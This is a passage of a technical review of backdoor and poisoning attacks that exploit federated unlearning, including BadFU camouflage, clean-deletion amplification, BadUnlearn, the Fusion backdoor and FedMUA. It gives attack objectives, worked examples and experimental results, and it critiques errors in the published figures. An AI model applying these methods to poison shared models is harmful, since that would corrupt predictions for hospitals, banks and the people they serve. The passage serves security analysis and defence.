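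After training, Hospital A asks the server to remove the influence of $D_c$. If the deletion works, the term $\nabla\mathcal{L}_c$ disappears and the attacker's extra contribution is $p_A\nabla\mathcal{L}_{bd}$.

Retraining removes the camouflage term completely, because A's dataset then contains only its clean images and its backdoor samples. This is an ordinary backdoor attack by one client, so the ASR after retraining measures how well ordinary poisoning works in that federation. The camouflage only determines when the backdoor appears. An approximate method may remove the term only partly, because it starts from a model that the camouflage influenced in every round.

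### Why camouflage has to rely on the rest of the image

An illustrative label count, not taken from the BadFU paper, helps explain how the masking works. Suppose the attacker adds 850 backdoor samples and 850 camouflage samples, with each group drawn evenly from ten classes. All the backdoor samples have the target label, and so do the 85 camouflage samples that really belong to the target class. The target label is therefore on 935 of the 1,700 triggered samples (55%), and each of the other nine labels is on 85 (5%).

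If the model used only the trigger, its best prediction for any image with the trigger would be the target class, and the ASR would be 100%. Equal numbers of backdoor and camouflage samples therefore hide the backdoor only if the model also uses the content of the image.

For example, if cats are not the target class, the triggered cat images include 85 with the target label and 85 with the label "cat". The clean images break this tie, because CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images of cats all teach the model to connect the shape of a cat with the right label. Only the attacker's 1,700 images contain the trigger, and their labels conflict.

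Honest clients help to hide the backdoor. Their updates strengthen the features that identify a cat, and averaging weakens any push towards the target label that the camouflage hasn't cancelled. Lu and colleagues add that only one client has trained on the trigger, so the global model learns a less consistent representation of it. They argue that camouflage like theirs is usually too weak to hide a backdoor in centralised training, but that the effects of federation make it sufficient.

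They don't test this with a centralised version of their own experiment, and earlier results are mixed. In its designers' centralised tests on CIFAR-10, BAMU's camouflage kept the attack success rate at 0.45%, but the rate was 36.71% when Huang and colleagues rebuilt it with different settings. Dilution by honest clients probably helps the camouflage, although some camouflage has worked without it.

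Once the server has deleted the camouflage, the 850 remaining triggered samples all have the target label. Averaging still weakens the attacker's contribution, but no honest client has an image with the trigger, so no client's data contradicts the link between the trigger and the target. The model can learn that link over many rounds, even from one client in five.

### What the experiments found

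Lu and colleagues simulated five clients, one of them malicious, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. In most tests, 70% of each client's data came from a few dominant classes. They ran every experiment three times with different random seeds and reported the averages but not the spread between runs.

The attacker put the trigger into 1,000 images for MNIST and 850 for each of the other datasets. It isn't clear whether those totals include the camouflage samples, and the description of the set-up doesn't give the ratio of camouflage to backdoor samples in the main tests. The table shows the ASR in those tests, which used federated averaging.

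| Dataset and network | Trigger | ASR before deletion | ASR after retraining | ASR after FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SimpleNN | BadNets | 24.08% | 96.95% | 90.36% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | BadNets | 19.87% | 91.96% | 68.55% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | BadNets | 21.55% | 99.32% | 90.76% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | BadNets | 11.33% | 91.02% | 49.23% |
| MNIST, SimpleNN | Blended | 28.46% | 98.99% | 96.90% |
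| MNIST, LeNet-5 | Blended | 16.44% | 95.76% | 82.26% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Blended | 15.85% | 70.30% | 53.72% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Blended | 15.99% | 80.14% | 53.34% |

The attack works in these simulations. With ResNet-18 and the BadNets trigger, the ASR rose from 21.55% to 99.32% after retraining and to 90.76% after FedEraser. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.84% before the deletion to 83.90% after retraining and 83.19% after FedEraser. A model trained without an attacker reached 85.64%. A server could easily attribute a drop of one or two points to the loss of some training data.

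The backdoor is already partly active before the deletion. On MNIST, the SimpleNN model classified 97.43% of ordinary digits correctly but put about a quarter of the marked digits into the target class. A small patch would be unlikely to do that to a clean model. Lu and colleagues don't report the ASR of a model trained without the attacker, so it's uncertain how much of this effect comes from the backdoor, but anyone who knew the trigger could probably have found the backdoor before the deletion request arrived. The server doesn't know the trigger, which protects the attacker at least as much as the camouflage does.

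In Lu and colleagues' tests with FedEraser, the ASR varied with the network. With the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, it was 90.76% for ResNet-18 and 49.23% for VGG-16. They nevertheless conclude that the choice of network has no significant effect, and use only SimpleNN and ResNet-18 in most of their later tests. The later FedEraser results may therefore overstate how well the attack works on other networks.

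The data distribution affected the BadNets trigger less than the Blended trigger. With Dirichlet sampling on CIFAR-10, the ASR for BadNets after retraining was 98.15%, close to the 99.32% in the main test, while the ASR for Blended rose from 70.30% to 92.22%. On MNIST, though, the camouflage hid Blended poorly, with an ASR of 40.31% before any deletion.

#### FedU and SIFU

Lu and colleagues tested the two other approximate methods once each. With SIFU on CIFAR-10, where they limited the rollback to half of the training rounds, the ASR rose from 14.69% to 85.59%. With FedU on MNIST, it rose from 24.11% to 60.12%.

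As designed, FedEraser and SIFU remove whole clients, which would remove the backdoor along with the camouflage. Lu and colleagues report results for both methods but don't explain how they changed them to delete only some of a client's samples. Until someone publishes that detail, a federation running either method in its original form can't assume that it faces the same risk. The missing detail doesn't affect the results for retraining and FedU.

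#### More camouflage and more classes

In another test, the number of camouflage samples varied from half to twice the number of backdoor samples. The ASR before deletion fell from about 40% to below 20% as the camouflage increased. After deletion it stayed above 90% on MNIST and at around 80% on CIFAR-10, whatever the ratio. (The second figure is lower than the 90.76% and 99.32% in the main test, and Lu and colleagues don't say why.)

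The label count also supports this. With 1,700 camouflage samples instead of 850, 40% of the triggered samples would have the target label instead of 55%. But the attacker would have to request the deletion of more images. If the five clients held equal shares of CIFAR-10, 1,700 images would be a substantial part of one client's data.

Masking was weaker on CIFAR-100. With equal numbers of camouflage and backdoor samples, the ASR before deletion was 39.62% for BadNets and 39.43% for Blended. Doubling the number of camouflage samples lowered these to 26.84% and 23.67%. After retraining, the ASR for BadNets was above 99% at both camouflage levels.

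The number of classes probably explains much of this. If the attacker spread 850 camouflage samples over 100 classes, each class would have eight or nine, compared with 85 in the ten-class example. The model's predictions on clean images were also weaker, with an accuracy of about 61%, so the trigger could override them more easily. The attack may be difficult on real tasks with many classes for the same reason, although it would not be on an X-ray model with three.

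#### Requests from an honest client

A backdoor that activates whenever any client deletes data is of little use to an attacker who wants to control the timing. Lu and colleagues therefore had an honest client request unlearning while the camouflage data stayed in place. With the BadNets trigger, the attack success rate fell from 24.09% to 14.03% on MNIST and from 21.55% to 10.22% on CIFAR-10. With the Blended trigger, it fell from 28.46% to 22.61% on MNIST and barely changed on CIFAR-10.

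This fits the mechanism, since an honest request removes neither the backdoor samples nor the camouflage. But it is a single scenario, and the paper doesn't specify how much data the honest client deleted. The experiment doesn't rule out that a large honest deletion could expose the backdoor by removing many of the clean images that help hide it.

Lu and colleagues also did not test a series of small requests from the attacker. If the pattern Zhang and colleagues found in centralised training also holds in federated learning, most of the rise would come with the last few deletions.

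### Errors in the published figures

The BadFU paper reports different ASRs after FedEraser in its text and its table. The text gives 65% for VGG-16 and 50% for LeNet-5, but the table gives 49.23% for VGG-16 and 68.55% for LeNet-5. Lu and colleagues seem to have swapped the two networks in the text and rounded loosely. The results above follow the table.

A second error affects the FedProx tests. For CIFAR-10 with the BadNets trigger, the paper lists clean accuracies of 97.52% before deletion, 97.53% after retraining and 96.78% after FedEraser. The same network scored between 83% and 88% under the other aggregation methods. The FedProx figures are almost identical to those for MNIST with BadNets, so they look like MNIST results copied into the wrong place.

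The results for MNIST with the Blended trigger under FedProx may have been swapped with those for CIFAR-10 with BadNets. The MNIST entry lists a clean accuracy of 83.85%, while every other MNIST model in the comparison scored about 95% or more. Swapping the two sets of results would make both clean accuracies plausible. The attack figures would also make sense, because the ASRs listed for CIFAR-10 with BadNets (29.80%, 99.20% and 95.98%) closely match the results for MNIST with Blended under federated averaging.

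If that is what happened, the ASR on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and FedProx was 65.38% after FedEraser, and the 95.98% belongs to MNIST. Lu and colleagues remark on the low ASR for MNIST with Blended under FedProx, so they may have been commenting on a misplaced result. The error doesn't affect the finding that retraining activates the backdoor, because the ASR after retraining is above 97% in both entries.

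Lu and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 21 August 2025. Its record lists no revisions, and no published version has been found, though one may exist. Its figures should therefore be treated as coming from a preprint that still needs correcting.

### Why more faithful deletion makes the backdoor stronger

In BadFU, even a model retrained without the forget set has a backdoor, because the backdoor samples are still in the remaining data. An unlearning method that reproduces that model more closely therefore reproduces more of the backdoor. Di and colleagues used the same argument to predict that Hidden Poison would work against any approximate unlearning method with a proven guarantee.

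The formal guarantee introduced with SIFU makes this precise. Suppose a method offered it for individual samples, so that the comparison is with $\mathcal{M}(D\setminus F)$, the model trained without the forget set $F$. Let $S$ be the set of parameter values for which the backdoor works, say with an ASR above 90%. The guarantee implies that

$$P\big(f(\mathcal{M}(D))\in S\big) \ge e^{-\epsilon}\Big(P\big(f(\mathcal{M}(D\setminus F))\in S\big)-\delta\Big)$$

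Suppose retraining followed by the same noise would give a working backdoor 95% of the time, and the deletion is certified with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The certificate would then guarantee that the unlearned model has a working backdoor at least 85% of the time. Noise could prevent this only if it also damaged the backdoor in the retrained model, and noise that strong might well reduce clean accuracy.

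The experiments fit the argument. In all 24 settings where Lu and colleagues report results for both retraining and FedEraser, retraining gave the higher ASR, by between half a percentage point and 42 points. In centralised training on CIFAR-10, BAMU's ASR was 100% after retraining and about 50% after the two approximate methods.

A lower ASR after FedEraser is therefore not in itself a good result for the server, because it probably means that the method hasn't fully removed the influence of the camouflage data the client asked it to delete. A server that replaced FedEraser with retraining, perhaps to satisfy a regulator, would delete data more completely but also make this attack stronger.

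The comparison between the approximate methods is less certain. SIFU has a theoretical guarantee for removing whole clients and FedEraser has none, yet on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 the ASR was 85.59% after SIFU and 90.76% after FedEraser. The difference might come from SIFU's added noise, the limit on its rollback, or the undocumented change that let it delete individual samples. Lu and colleagues didn't measure how closely each unlearned model resembled the retrained one, which would have tested the explanation directly.

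## Amplifying a weak backdoor through clean deletions and unlearning rounds

BadFU needs camouflage samples that hide the backdoor until the attacker deletes them, but an attacker can use unlearning to strengthen a backdoor without camouflage. The attacker can request the deletion of ordinary, correctly labelled samples, chosen because their removal makes the model more responsive to a trigger. It can also use the unlearning rounds to send the server a backdoor it prepared earlier. Researchers have tested the first approach on centralised models and the second in federated learning.

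### How deleting clean data can help a trigger

Many approximate methods delete a sample by reversing part of what the model learned from it. Liu et al. use first-order unlearning as their main example. Training lowers the loss on each sample, so this method takes one step that raises the loss on the forget set $F$:

$$\theta_u = \theta + \mu \sum_{(x,y)\in F} \nabla \ell(x,y;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta_u$ are the parameters before and after the deletion, and $\mu$ is a small number that sets the strength of the step.

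The step also changes how the model treats other inputs. Let $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ be the loss that is low when images with the trigger receive the target label. By the usual linear approximation, the deletion changes it by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{bd} \approx \mu \sum_{(x,y)\in F} \nabla \ell(x,y;\theta)\cdot\nabla \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta)$$

Each sample in the forget set contributes one term to the sum, and the terms can have either sign. For example, if a model has two parameters and the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ is (1, 0.5), deleting a sample with gradient (0.4, 0.2) raises the backdoor loss by 0.5μ, which weakens the trigger. Deleting a sample with gradient (−0.4, 0.2) lowers the loss by 0.3μ, which strengthens the trigger.

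A sample whose deletion strengthens the backdoor can be clean. It is an ordinary image that taught the model something that also helps it resist the trigger. Deleting other samples weakens the backdoor, and in a random forget set the two effects tend to offset each other. An attacker can request the deletion of only the samples whose removal strengthens the backdoor.

### An attack that poisons nothing

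In the first attack by Liu et al., the attacker contributes only clean data to a central provider. After training, it chooses the forget set and the trigger together by solving

$$\min_{F\subseteq D_A,\ \tau}\ \ \alpha\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}\ell(x,y;\theta_u) \;+\; \beta\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}\ell(x+\tau,y_t;\theta_u) \;+\; \gamma\,|F| \qquad \text{with } \lVert\tau\rVert\le\epsilon$$

where $D_A$ is the attacker's training data and $D_t$ is a separate set of test images that it holds. The first term keeps the unlearned model accurate on ordinary images, the second makes it give triggered images the target label, and the third keeps the request small. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between these aims, and $\epsilon$ limits how visible the trigger can be. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the one in the unlearning guarantee.)

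Each sample is either in the forget set or out of it, so the attacker can't solve the problem directly with gradients. Liu et al. therefore give each sample a probability of inclusion, alternate between optimizing the probabilities and the trigger, and then delete the samples whose probability exceeds one half.

The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 whose clean accuracy was 91.0% before any deletion. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after the deletion, with clean accuracy in brackets, for three approximate unlearning methods. The second-order method also uses the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of the deleted samples, and Unrolling SGD approximates undoing the original training steps.

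| Attacker's share of the training data | First-order | Second-order | Unrolling SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.3% (87.1%) | 64.7% (88.8%) | 58.1% (89.1%) |
| 30% | 84.8% (83.5%) | 78.8% (86.6%) | 80.7% (84.3%) |
| 50% | 92.3% (78.9%) | 80.9% (84.6%) | 85.8% (80.6%) |

The forget sets made up only 2.1% to 4.3% of the training set. On 100 classes from Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of slightly larger photographs, the ASR ranged from 50.7% to 90.1%, and the attacker deleted 2.7% to 8.0% of the training set.

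As a baseline, Liu et al. deleted the same number of randomly chosen samples and used a random trigger. The baseline's ASR never exceeded 2.2% on CIFAR-10. But the attack differs from the baseline in both its choice of deleted samples and its optimised trigger, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the attack's success.

The distinction matters because a carefully computed pattern, called an adversarial perturbation, can fool even a model with no backdoor on many images. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, guard against this in their unlearning attack by requiring a clean model to classify triggered images correctly. Liu et al. have no such requirement, and they don't report how well their optimised trigger worked before the deletion.

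Their results suggest that the deletion has some effect. As the attacker's share of the data rose from 10% to 50%, the ASR under first-order unlearning rose from 72.3% to 92.3%. The limit on the trigger and the size of the attacker's test set stayed the same, so the extra 20 points probably came from a wider choice of samples to delete. It is unknown how much of the original 72.3% would have been there without any deletion, but running the optimised trigger on the original model would show this.

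The attack also lowers clean accuracy. With a 50% share and first-order unlearning, clean accuracy fell by 12 points, compared with about 6 points when the same number of random samples were deleted. A server that knew the usual effect of an honest request of that size would therefore have reason to look more closely. With a 10% share, clean accuracy fell by about 4 points under the attack and about 2 under random deletion, a difference that would be much easier to miss.

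### Planting a few triggered images first

In the second attack by Liu et al., the attacker chooses the trigger in advance and adds it to a few training images from the target class, leaving their labels unchanged. The trigger consists of small, hard-to-see changes to an image's medium and fine detail.

At this stage, the model learns only a weak link between the trigger and the target label. If the target class is birds, every triggered training image shows a bird and has the label "bird", so the model can classify it correctly without using the trigger. To pick clean or poisoned samples from its own data whose deletion strengthens that link, the attacker then solves the same optimisation problem with the trigger held fixed.

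The experiment used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and first-order unlearning. The random baseline here kept the attacker's trigger and changed only the forget set, which makes the comparison much more informative.

| Poisoning rate | Attacker's share | ASR before deletion | ASR after random deletion | ASR after chosen deletion | Clean accuracy after chosen deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 23.0% | 22.6% | 45.0% | 88.2% |
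| 0.5% | 50% | 23.0% | 14.8% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 37.4% | 31.2% | 58.4% | 86.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 37.4% | 26.7% | 86.3% | 79.4% |

Deleting random samples weakened the backdoor or left it about as strong as before, whereas deleting the same number of chosen samples raised the ASR to 1.6–3.1 times its earlier level. This is the best evidence that choosing a clean-looking forget set can amplify a backdoor. Liu et al. don't report what the chosen samples had in common, such as their classes or whether any carried the trigger. That information would help anyone trying to recognise such a request.

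With a 10% share, the attack is much weaker than BadFU, whose ASR on the same dataset and network exceeded 90% with the BadNets trigger after retraining. Larger shares raised the ASR but reduced clean accuracy, which fell from 90.4% to 72.7% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and a share of 50%.

The backdoor is also not well hidden before the deletion. Liu et al. say the model shows no obvious backdoor behaviour at that stage, but a tester who knew the trigger would easily notice an ASR of 23% to 37%. As with BadFU, the backdoor escapes notice in large part because the server doesn't know what to look for.

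A small share of the training set can also be a large share of the attacker's images of the target class. If the poisoning rate refers to all 50,000 training images, 1% is 500 images. In these tests, an attacker with a 10% share held 500 images of the target class, so it would have had to put the trigger on all of them.

### Less precise deletion may help these attacks

BadFU was strongest after retraining, because precise deletion removed all the camouflage. Clean-deletion attacks seem to behave differently. In the first attack by Liu et al., the second-order method gave a lower ASR than the first-order method at every share on both datasets. Liu et al. suggest that the second-order method estimates the influence of the deleted samples more accurately and so changes the model less. Increasing $\mu$ in the first-order method raised the ASR and lowered clean accuracy.

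A likely reason is that a strong first-order step can push the model past the point that retraining would have reached, in a direction the attacker chooses. Retraining from scratch has no such step, so after the attack without poisoning, it would produce a model trained on a slightly smaller set of clean data, with no planted backdoor.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Liu et al. didn't test full retraining, though their second attack still beat the random baseline on SISA, the sharded form of retraining. But that test used a poisoning rate of 3%, compared with at most 1% in the main tests, and an attacker that knew the individual models and which shards held its data. At 3%, much of the backdoor could have come from ordinary poisoning.

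If the explanation is right, no choice of unlearning method protects against both attacks. Retraining would limit clean-deletion attacks and make BadFU stronger.

### A weak signal spread over many classes

In UNCLEAN, an attack by Arazzi and colleagues, the attacker also plants a malicious signal during training, but a weak one rather than a targeted backdoor. The attacker spreads the signal over images from several classes instead of concentrating it in the target class, and it is meant to be too faint to detect at that stage. The attacker later requests the deletion of unaltered images, which turns the weak signal into an effective backdoor. Zhao and colleagues describe these images as the clean counterparts of the poisoned samples.

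In an illustrative model that adds up evidence for each label, an ordinary picture of a cat gives the label "cat" a lead of 4 points over the target label, and the trigger gives the target label 2 points. Before the deletion, the model still classifies a cat picture with the trigger as a cat, by 2 points. If unlearning clean pictures weakens the model's use of ordinary cat features and cuts the 4-point lead to 1.5, the model still classifies a cat picture without the trigger correctly, but it gives one with the trigger the target label, by half a point.

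In this example, the deletion removed the clean images but left their altered versions, which weakened the evidence against the trigger without making the trigger itself stronger. This simplified account of how deleting clean data can favour a trigger doesn't explain how a signal spread over many classes comes to favour one target label. That depends on how the attacker designs the signal.

Deleting clean images in this way may also make the model worse at classifying them. Suppose accuracy on the forgotten images fell from 80% to 20%. Anyone who could test those images would easily see the drop. A model retrained without them should classify them about as well as other new images of the same kind. If the model normally gets around 80% of new images right, 20% on the forgotten ones would mean that the method had damaged its ability to recognise them, rather than only removing what it had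 learned from them. But an honest request might cause a similar drop under the same method, so a tester would need to compare the suspect request with an honest one.

In a federation, the server usually doesn't have the forgotten images, so it would depend on its own test set. Suppose the deletion damaged recognition of one class in ten, and accuracy on that class fell from 80% to 20%. Overall accuracy would fall by only about 6 points, which might be mistaken for the normal effect of losing data. Per-class accuracy would show the problem immediately. If the forget set covered several classes and the damage stayed mostly on the deleted images, both measures might barely change.

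Zhao and colleagues object that UNCLEAN's forget set isn't restricted to data the attacker submitted for training. A provider that checked each request against its records could therefore reject some or all of it. An attacker might avoid this by submitting both the clean and the altered version of each image, but the deletion would have to work with both versions in the training data. If the clean versions were never in the training data, full retraining would produce the same kind of model with or without the request, because there would be nothing to delete.

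### Whether clean deletions would work in a federation

Neither original paper tests its clean-deletion attack in federated learning. Parts of both attacks would carry over, but other parts depend on the unlearning method and the number of clients.

The attacker must be able to choose which samples to delete, so it needs a federation that accepts sample-level requests.

#### The attacker's share of the data

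Liu et al. tested shares from 10% to 50%. That range includes Hospital A in the earlier example, which has 10%, and one of five hospitals with equal amounts of data, which has 20%. A single phone among a million is far below it.

Splitting the data between clients doesn't by itself reduce a sample's influence on training. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) weight each client's loss in the federated objective by its share of the data. If the server combines gradients in the same proportions, as in FedSGD, each sample counts as much as it would in one central dataset. In federated averaging this holds only roughly, because clients take several steps between averaging rounds.

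The deletion would be more noticeable as a share of the client's own data than the overall percentages suggest. With a 10% share of the training set and first-order unlearning, the attacker that used no poison deleted 2.1% of the set, which is 21% of its own data. Hospital A would have to delete about 210 of its 1,000 X-rays. The server has access to the number of examples each client uses, so it could detect the drop to about 790, but it couldn't identify the deleted images.

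The mix of classes in the attacker's data also matters. Liu et al. gave the attacker a random sample with equal numbers from every class, and separate test images amounting to a fifth of the standard test set. A hospital with non-IID data may have few images of some classes, which would limit what it could delete and how well it could predict the effect on other hospitals' patients. For the second attack, it would also need enough images of the target class to carry the trigger.

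#### Access to the model

Federated learning gives the attacker better access than many centralised services do, because each client receives the global model. Liu et al. also tested an attacker that could only query the provider's model and had to train a substitute to imitate it. With 40% of the data and no poisoning, the ASR ranged from 22.3% to 64.8%, depending on the architectures of the two models. A federated client could use the global model itself instead of a substitute.

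But the attacker must predict the model that will exist after the deletion. In a centralised system that uses first-order unlearning, the attacker can calculate that model from the current model and the forget set. In a federation, the result also depends on the updates other clients send during the unlearning rounds, which the attacker doesn't know. The attack success rate was 81% to 88% when the provider used the approximate unlearning method the attacker had planned for, and 68% to 78% when it used a different approximate method. The attack can therefore tolerate some error in the prediction, but these tests didn't include updates from other clients.

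Access to the model also makes the attack without poisoning less important. Any client that receives the final global model can look for an adversarial perturbation without requesting a deletion. The attack adds a new danger only if the deletion makes these perturbations much more effective or harder to see, which Liu et al. don't measure.

#### Dilution by other clients

In the centralised tests, the provider applies the unlearning step at full strength and then uses the resulting model. In FedU, the client includes the deletion in its own update, which the server averages with the others. If Hospital A changes a parameter by 0.5 and its weight is 0.1, the global value changes by only 0.05. This averaging would probably weaken the attack, since the ASR in the experiments by Liu et al. fell when the provider used a smaller step.

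The other clients also keep training on clean data, which may restore the ordinary features that the deletion weakened. This could hurt clean-deletion attacks more than BadFU. BadFU leaves mislabelled backdoor samples in the attacker's dataset, so the client trains the backdoor into the model again in every round. The attack without poisoning leaves no such samples, and in the other two attacks the remaining samples provide only a weak signal.

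Liu et al. tested the effect of other people's requests. When honest users supplied 60% of the deleted samples and the attacker supplied the other 40%, the ASR was still about 75%. This shows that other deletions don't easily cancel the attack, but the test didn't measure the effect of further honest training. A useful federated test would measure the ASR immediately after the client's deletion and again after each later round.

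An unlearning method that skips averaging, such as the feature-unlearning method of Gu and colleagues, would remove this obstacle. But in that method the client asks to remove a feature rather than a set of samples, so the clean-deletion attacks would have to be redesigned.

### Sending malicious updates during the unlearning rounds

In the second approach, the attacker uses the rounds that follow an unlearning request to send parameters it has chosen. This approach doesn't depend on the server's deletion producing a harmful model.

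Wang and colleagues describe a related attack, BadUnlearn, which applies when the server has found some malicious clients and is trying to rebuild the model without them. In FedRecover, one of the rebuilding methods they study, the server estimates many of the remaining clients' updates from its records but asks for real updates in certain rounds. Malicious clients that the server hasn't found can use those rounds to keep the rebuilt model close to the old poisoned one.

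Wang and colleagues simulated 100 clients on MNIST, 20 of them malicious. The server removed those 20 and began unlearning with the other 80, of which another 20% were malicious. They report that BadUnlearn could defeat existing unlearning methods. By default, though, they assumed the attacker knew every client's update and the server's aggregation rule, which is much more than BadFU requires. Their default attack during training also damaged the model in general instead of planting a backdoor.

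The published objective appears to contain an error. It minimises the distance between the old poisoned model and the combined client update, but elsewhere the paper treats an update as a change that the server applies to a model. To keep the new model close to the old one, the objective would have to use the distance between those two models.

BadUnlearn preserves existing poison, whereas the Fusion backdoor, from *Malicious Forgetting*, adds a backdoor while malicious clients pretend to withdraw their data. The full paper does not appear to be openly available, and the public abstract only outlines the method.

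The attackers first prepare a subnetwork, a small part of a neural network. They build it during training from units that are sensitive to the trigger, within the layers that matter most to a backdoor. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) explains one way to find such backdoor-critical layers. A malicious client replaces one layer at a time in a backdoored model with the same layer from a benign model. If replacing a layer greatly reduces the backdoor's success, that layer is important to the backdoor. The Fusion abstract doesn't specify whether its attack uses the same procedure.

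During the unlearning rounds, the malicious clients quickly merge the prepared subnetwork into the global model. The deletion request gives them a reason to take part in those rounds and to send unusual updates. The contents of the forget set may therefore matter much less than in BadFU or the clean-deletion attacks. Finding only harmless samples in it would not rule out this attack.

A simple calculation shows why a prepared backdoor would help when there are few rounds. Suppose the attackers together have weight $p$ in the average and always return the value they want for a parameter, while the honest clients leave the parameter where it is. After $R$ rounds, the global value has covered a fraction

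$$1-(1-p)^R$$

of the distance to the attackers' value. With a weight of 0.2, the attackers would cover 20% of the distance in one round and 67% in five. With a weight of 0.01, they would cover only about 5% in five rounds. Honest clients would normally push back, so real progress could be slower. An attacker that already knows which few parameters to change can use every available round to change them, instead of spending some of those rounds learning the backdoor.

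*Malicious Forgetting* reports a backdoor success rate of up to 99% across different datasets and unlearning methods. The abstract doesn't give the average or lowest rate, the number of malicious clients, their share of the data, the number of unlearning rounds, or the ASR before unlearning. Without those figures, readers can't compare the 99% directly with BadFU's results or use it to estimate the risk to a particular federation.

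The abstract also does not report how long the backdoor survives once honest training resumes. This could matter because some unlearning procedures end with a period of honest training. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers propose a procedure in which the server applies corrective updates for a few rounds and honest clients then fine-tune the model. Testing the Fusion backdoor before and after such a period would show whether a federation could weaken it by continuing to train.

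## Why an attacker changes features rather than labels

To make the shared model misjudge one person, an attacker using FedMUA changes the features of its own training samples that resemble that person. In a credit-scoring system, for example, it might replace the contents of fields such as race or gender. Chen and colleagues rejected changing the labels, arguing that a server could easily detect changed labels in a deletion request. They expect the malicious request to pass as an ordinary one because honest clients sometimes ask a federation to forget a feature.

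FedMUA does not plant a backdoor, but the designers of some backdoor attacks make a similar argument about the labels in a forget set. If the argument is wrong, a defender who relies on it could check the wrong part of the data.

### Finding the samples that support the victim's prediction

The attack has two steps. In the first, the attacker uses influence functions to find which of its training samples do most to keep the prediction for the victim correct. Let $z_t=(x_t,y_t)$ be the victim's record with its correct label, $z=(x,y)$ one of the attacker's samples and $w$ the model's parameters. The influence of $z$ on the victim is

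$$I(z,z_t) = -\nabla L(z_t,w)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,w)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. The result estimates how the loss on the victim's record would change if $z$ counted for slightly more in training. A negative value means that $z$ lowers the victim's loss and so supports the correct prediction. FedU uses the same mathematics to delete a sample's influence.

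The attacker selects the samples with the most negative values. (The published formula takes the maximum, which would select the opposite samples, but the accompanying text makes clear that the most negative are intended.) The attacker then keeps only those that share one label, because altering samples from different classes would push the prediction in different directions.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose a bank describes each customer by income and savings, both measured relative to the average customer. The label is +1 for a high credit rating and −1 for a low one. The model gives a customer the score $w\cdot x$ and predicts a high rating if the score is positive. Let each sample's loss be $-y\,(w\cdot x)$, and let training add a penalty of $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the total loss to keep the weights small. The Hessian is then the identity matrix and the influence simplifies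 to

$$I(z,z_t) = -\,y_t\,y\,(x\cdot x_t)$$

The victim is a customer of another bank, with features (3, 1) and a high rating. The attacker holds four samples.

| Sample | Features | Rating | Influence on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 2) | High | −5 |
| Q | (1, 1) | High | −4 |
| R | (−2, 0) | Low | −6 |
| S | (1, 0) | Low | +3 |

P and Q support the victim's high rating because they are fairly well-off customers with high ratings. R has a low rating but supports the victim's high rating even more strongly, because the model learns from R that a below-average income goes with a low rating. S weakens support for the victim's high rating because it pairs an above-average income with a low rating. Since the chosen samples must share a label, the attacker can use either P and Q or R alone.

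### Moving the samples towards the victim

In the second step, the attacker changes the features of each chosen sample $x_j$ by an amount $\delta_j$:

$$x'_j = x_j - \delta_j, \qquad \lVert x'_j - x_t\rVert \le \zeta, \qquad \lVert\delta_j\rVert \le \epsilon$$

The number $\zeta$ is small and requires the moved sample to end up close to the victim. The number $\epsilon$ limits how far the sample can move, which is meant to protect the model's accuracy for everyone else. (It is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in the unlearning guarantee.)

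This limit did not really restrict the attack in the main experiments. Chen and colleagues define its largest value as the full distance between the sample and the victim, and the results they report for that value are identical to their main results. A sample moved the full distance to the victim has exactly the same features as the victim.

In the example, P is about 2.24 from the victim and Q is 2 away. Moving them halfway to the victim puts them at (2, 1.5) and (2, 1). Moving them all the way puts both at (3, 1).

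### Does the model unlearn the moved samples or learn them?

The paper supports two accounts of what happens next. In the first, the attacker puts the moved samples in the forget set. Because these samples resemble the victim more closely than the originals did, unlearning them removes more of what the model has learned about such customers. Chen and colleagues describe the attack this way in their introduction, giving its aim as making the model unlearn more than intended. Lu and colleagues read it the same way and object that the attacker asks the server to unlearn perturbed data that may never have been in the training set.

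In the second account, the attacker asks the model to forget the differences $\delta_j$. Removing $\delta_j$ from $x_j$ leaves $x'_j$, so the client trains on the moved samples and the model learns them. This matches the formal description, in which the malicious client sends the server a local model trained without the differences. It also matches Chen and colleagues' later remark that more malicious requests make the global model more likely to learn the samples' malicious characteristics.

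Chen and colleagues don't clearly state how the chosen samples' labels relate to the victim's. Their influence formula uses the same symbol for both labels, which suggests that they match. But in describing the second step, they write that the moved samples are "now assigned a different label than that of the target sample". If the attacker assigned that label, FedMUA would be changing labels, which Chen and colleagues say it avoids. They may only mean that the samples came from another class to begin with.

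The example shows which combinations could work. Each training sample in this simple model adds $y\,(x\cdot x_t)$ to the victim's score. Suppose the score from all the clients' data is 12. Unlearning a moved sample subtracts that sample's contribution from the score. Learning it replaces the original sample's contribution with the moved one's.

| What the model does with the moved samples | Samples used | Victim's score after moving them halfway | Victim's score after moving them all the way |
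|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearns them | P and Q (victim's label) | −2.5 | −8 |
| Unlearns them | R (other label) | 14 | 22 |
| Learns them | P and Q (victim's label) | 17.5 | 23 |
| Learns them | R (other label) | 4 | −4 |

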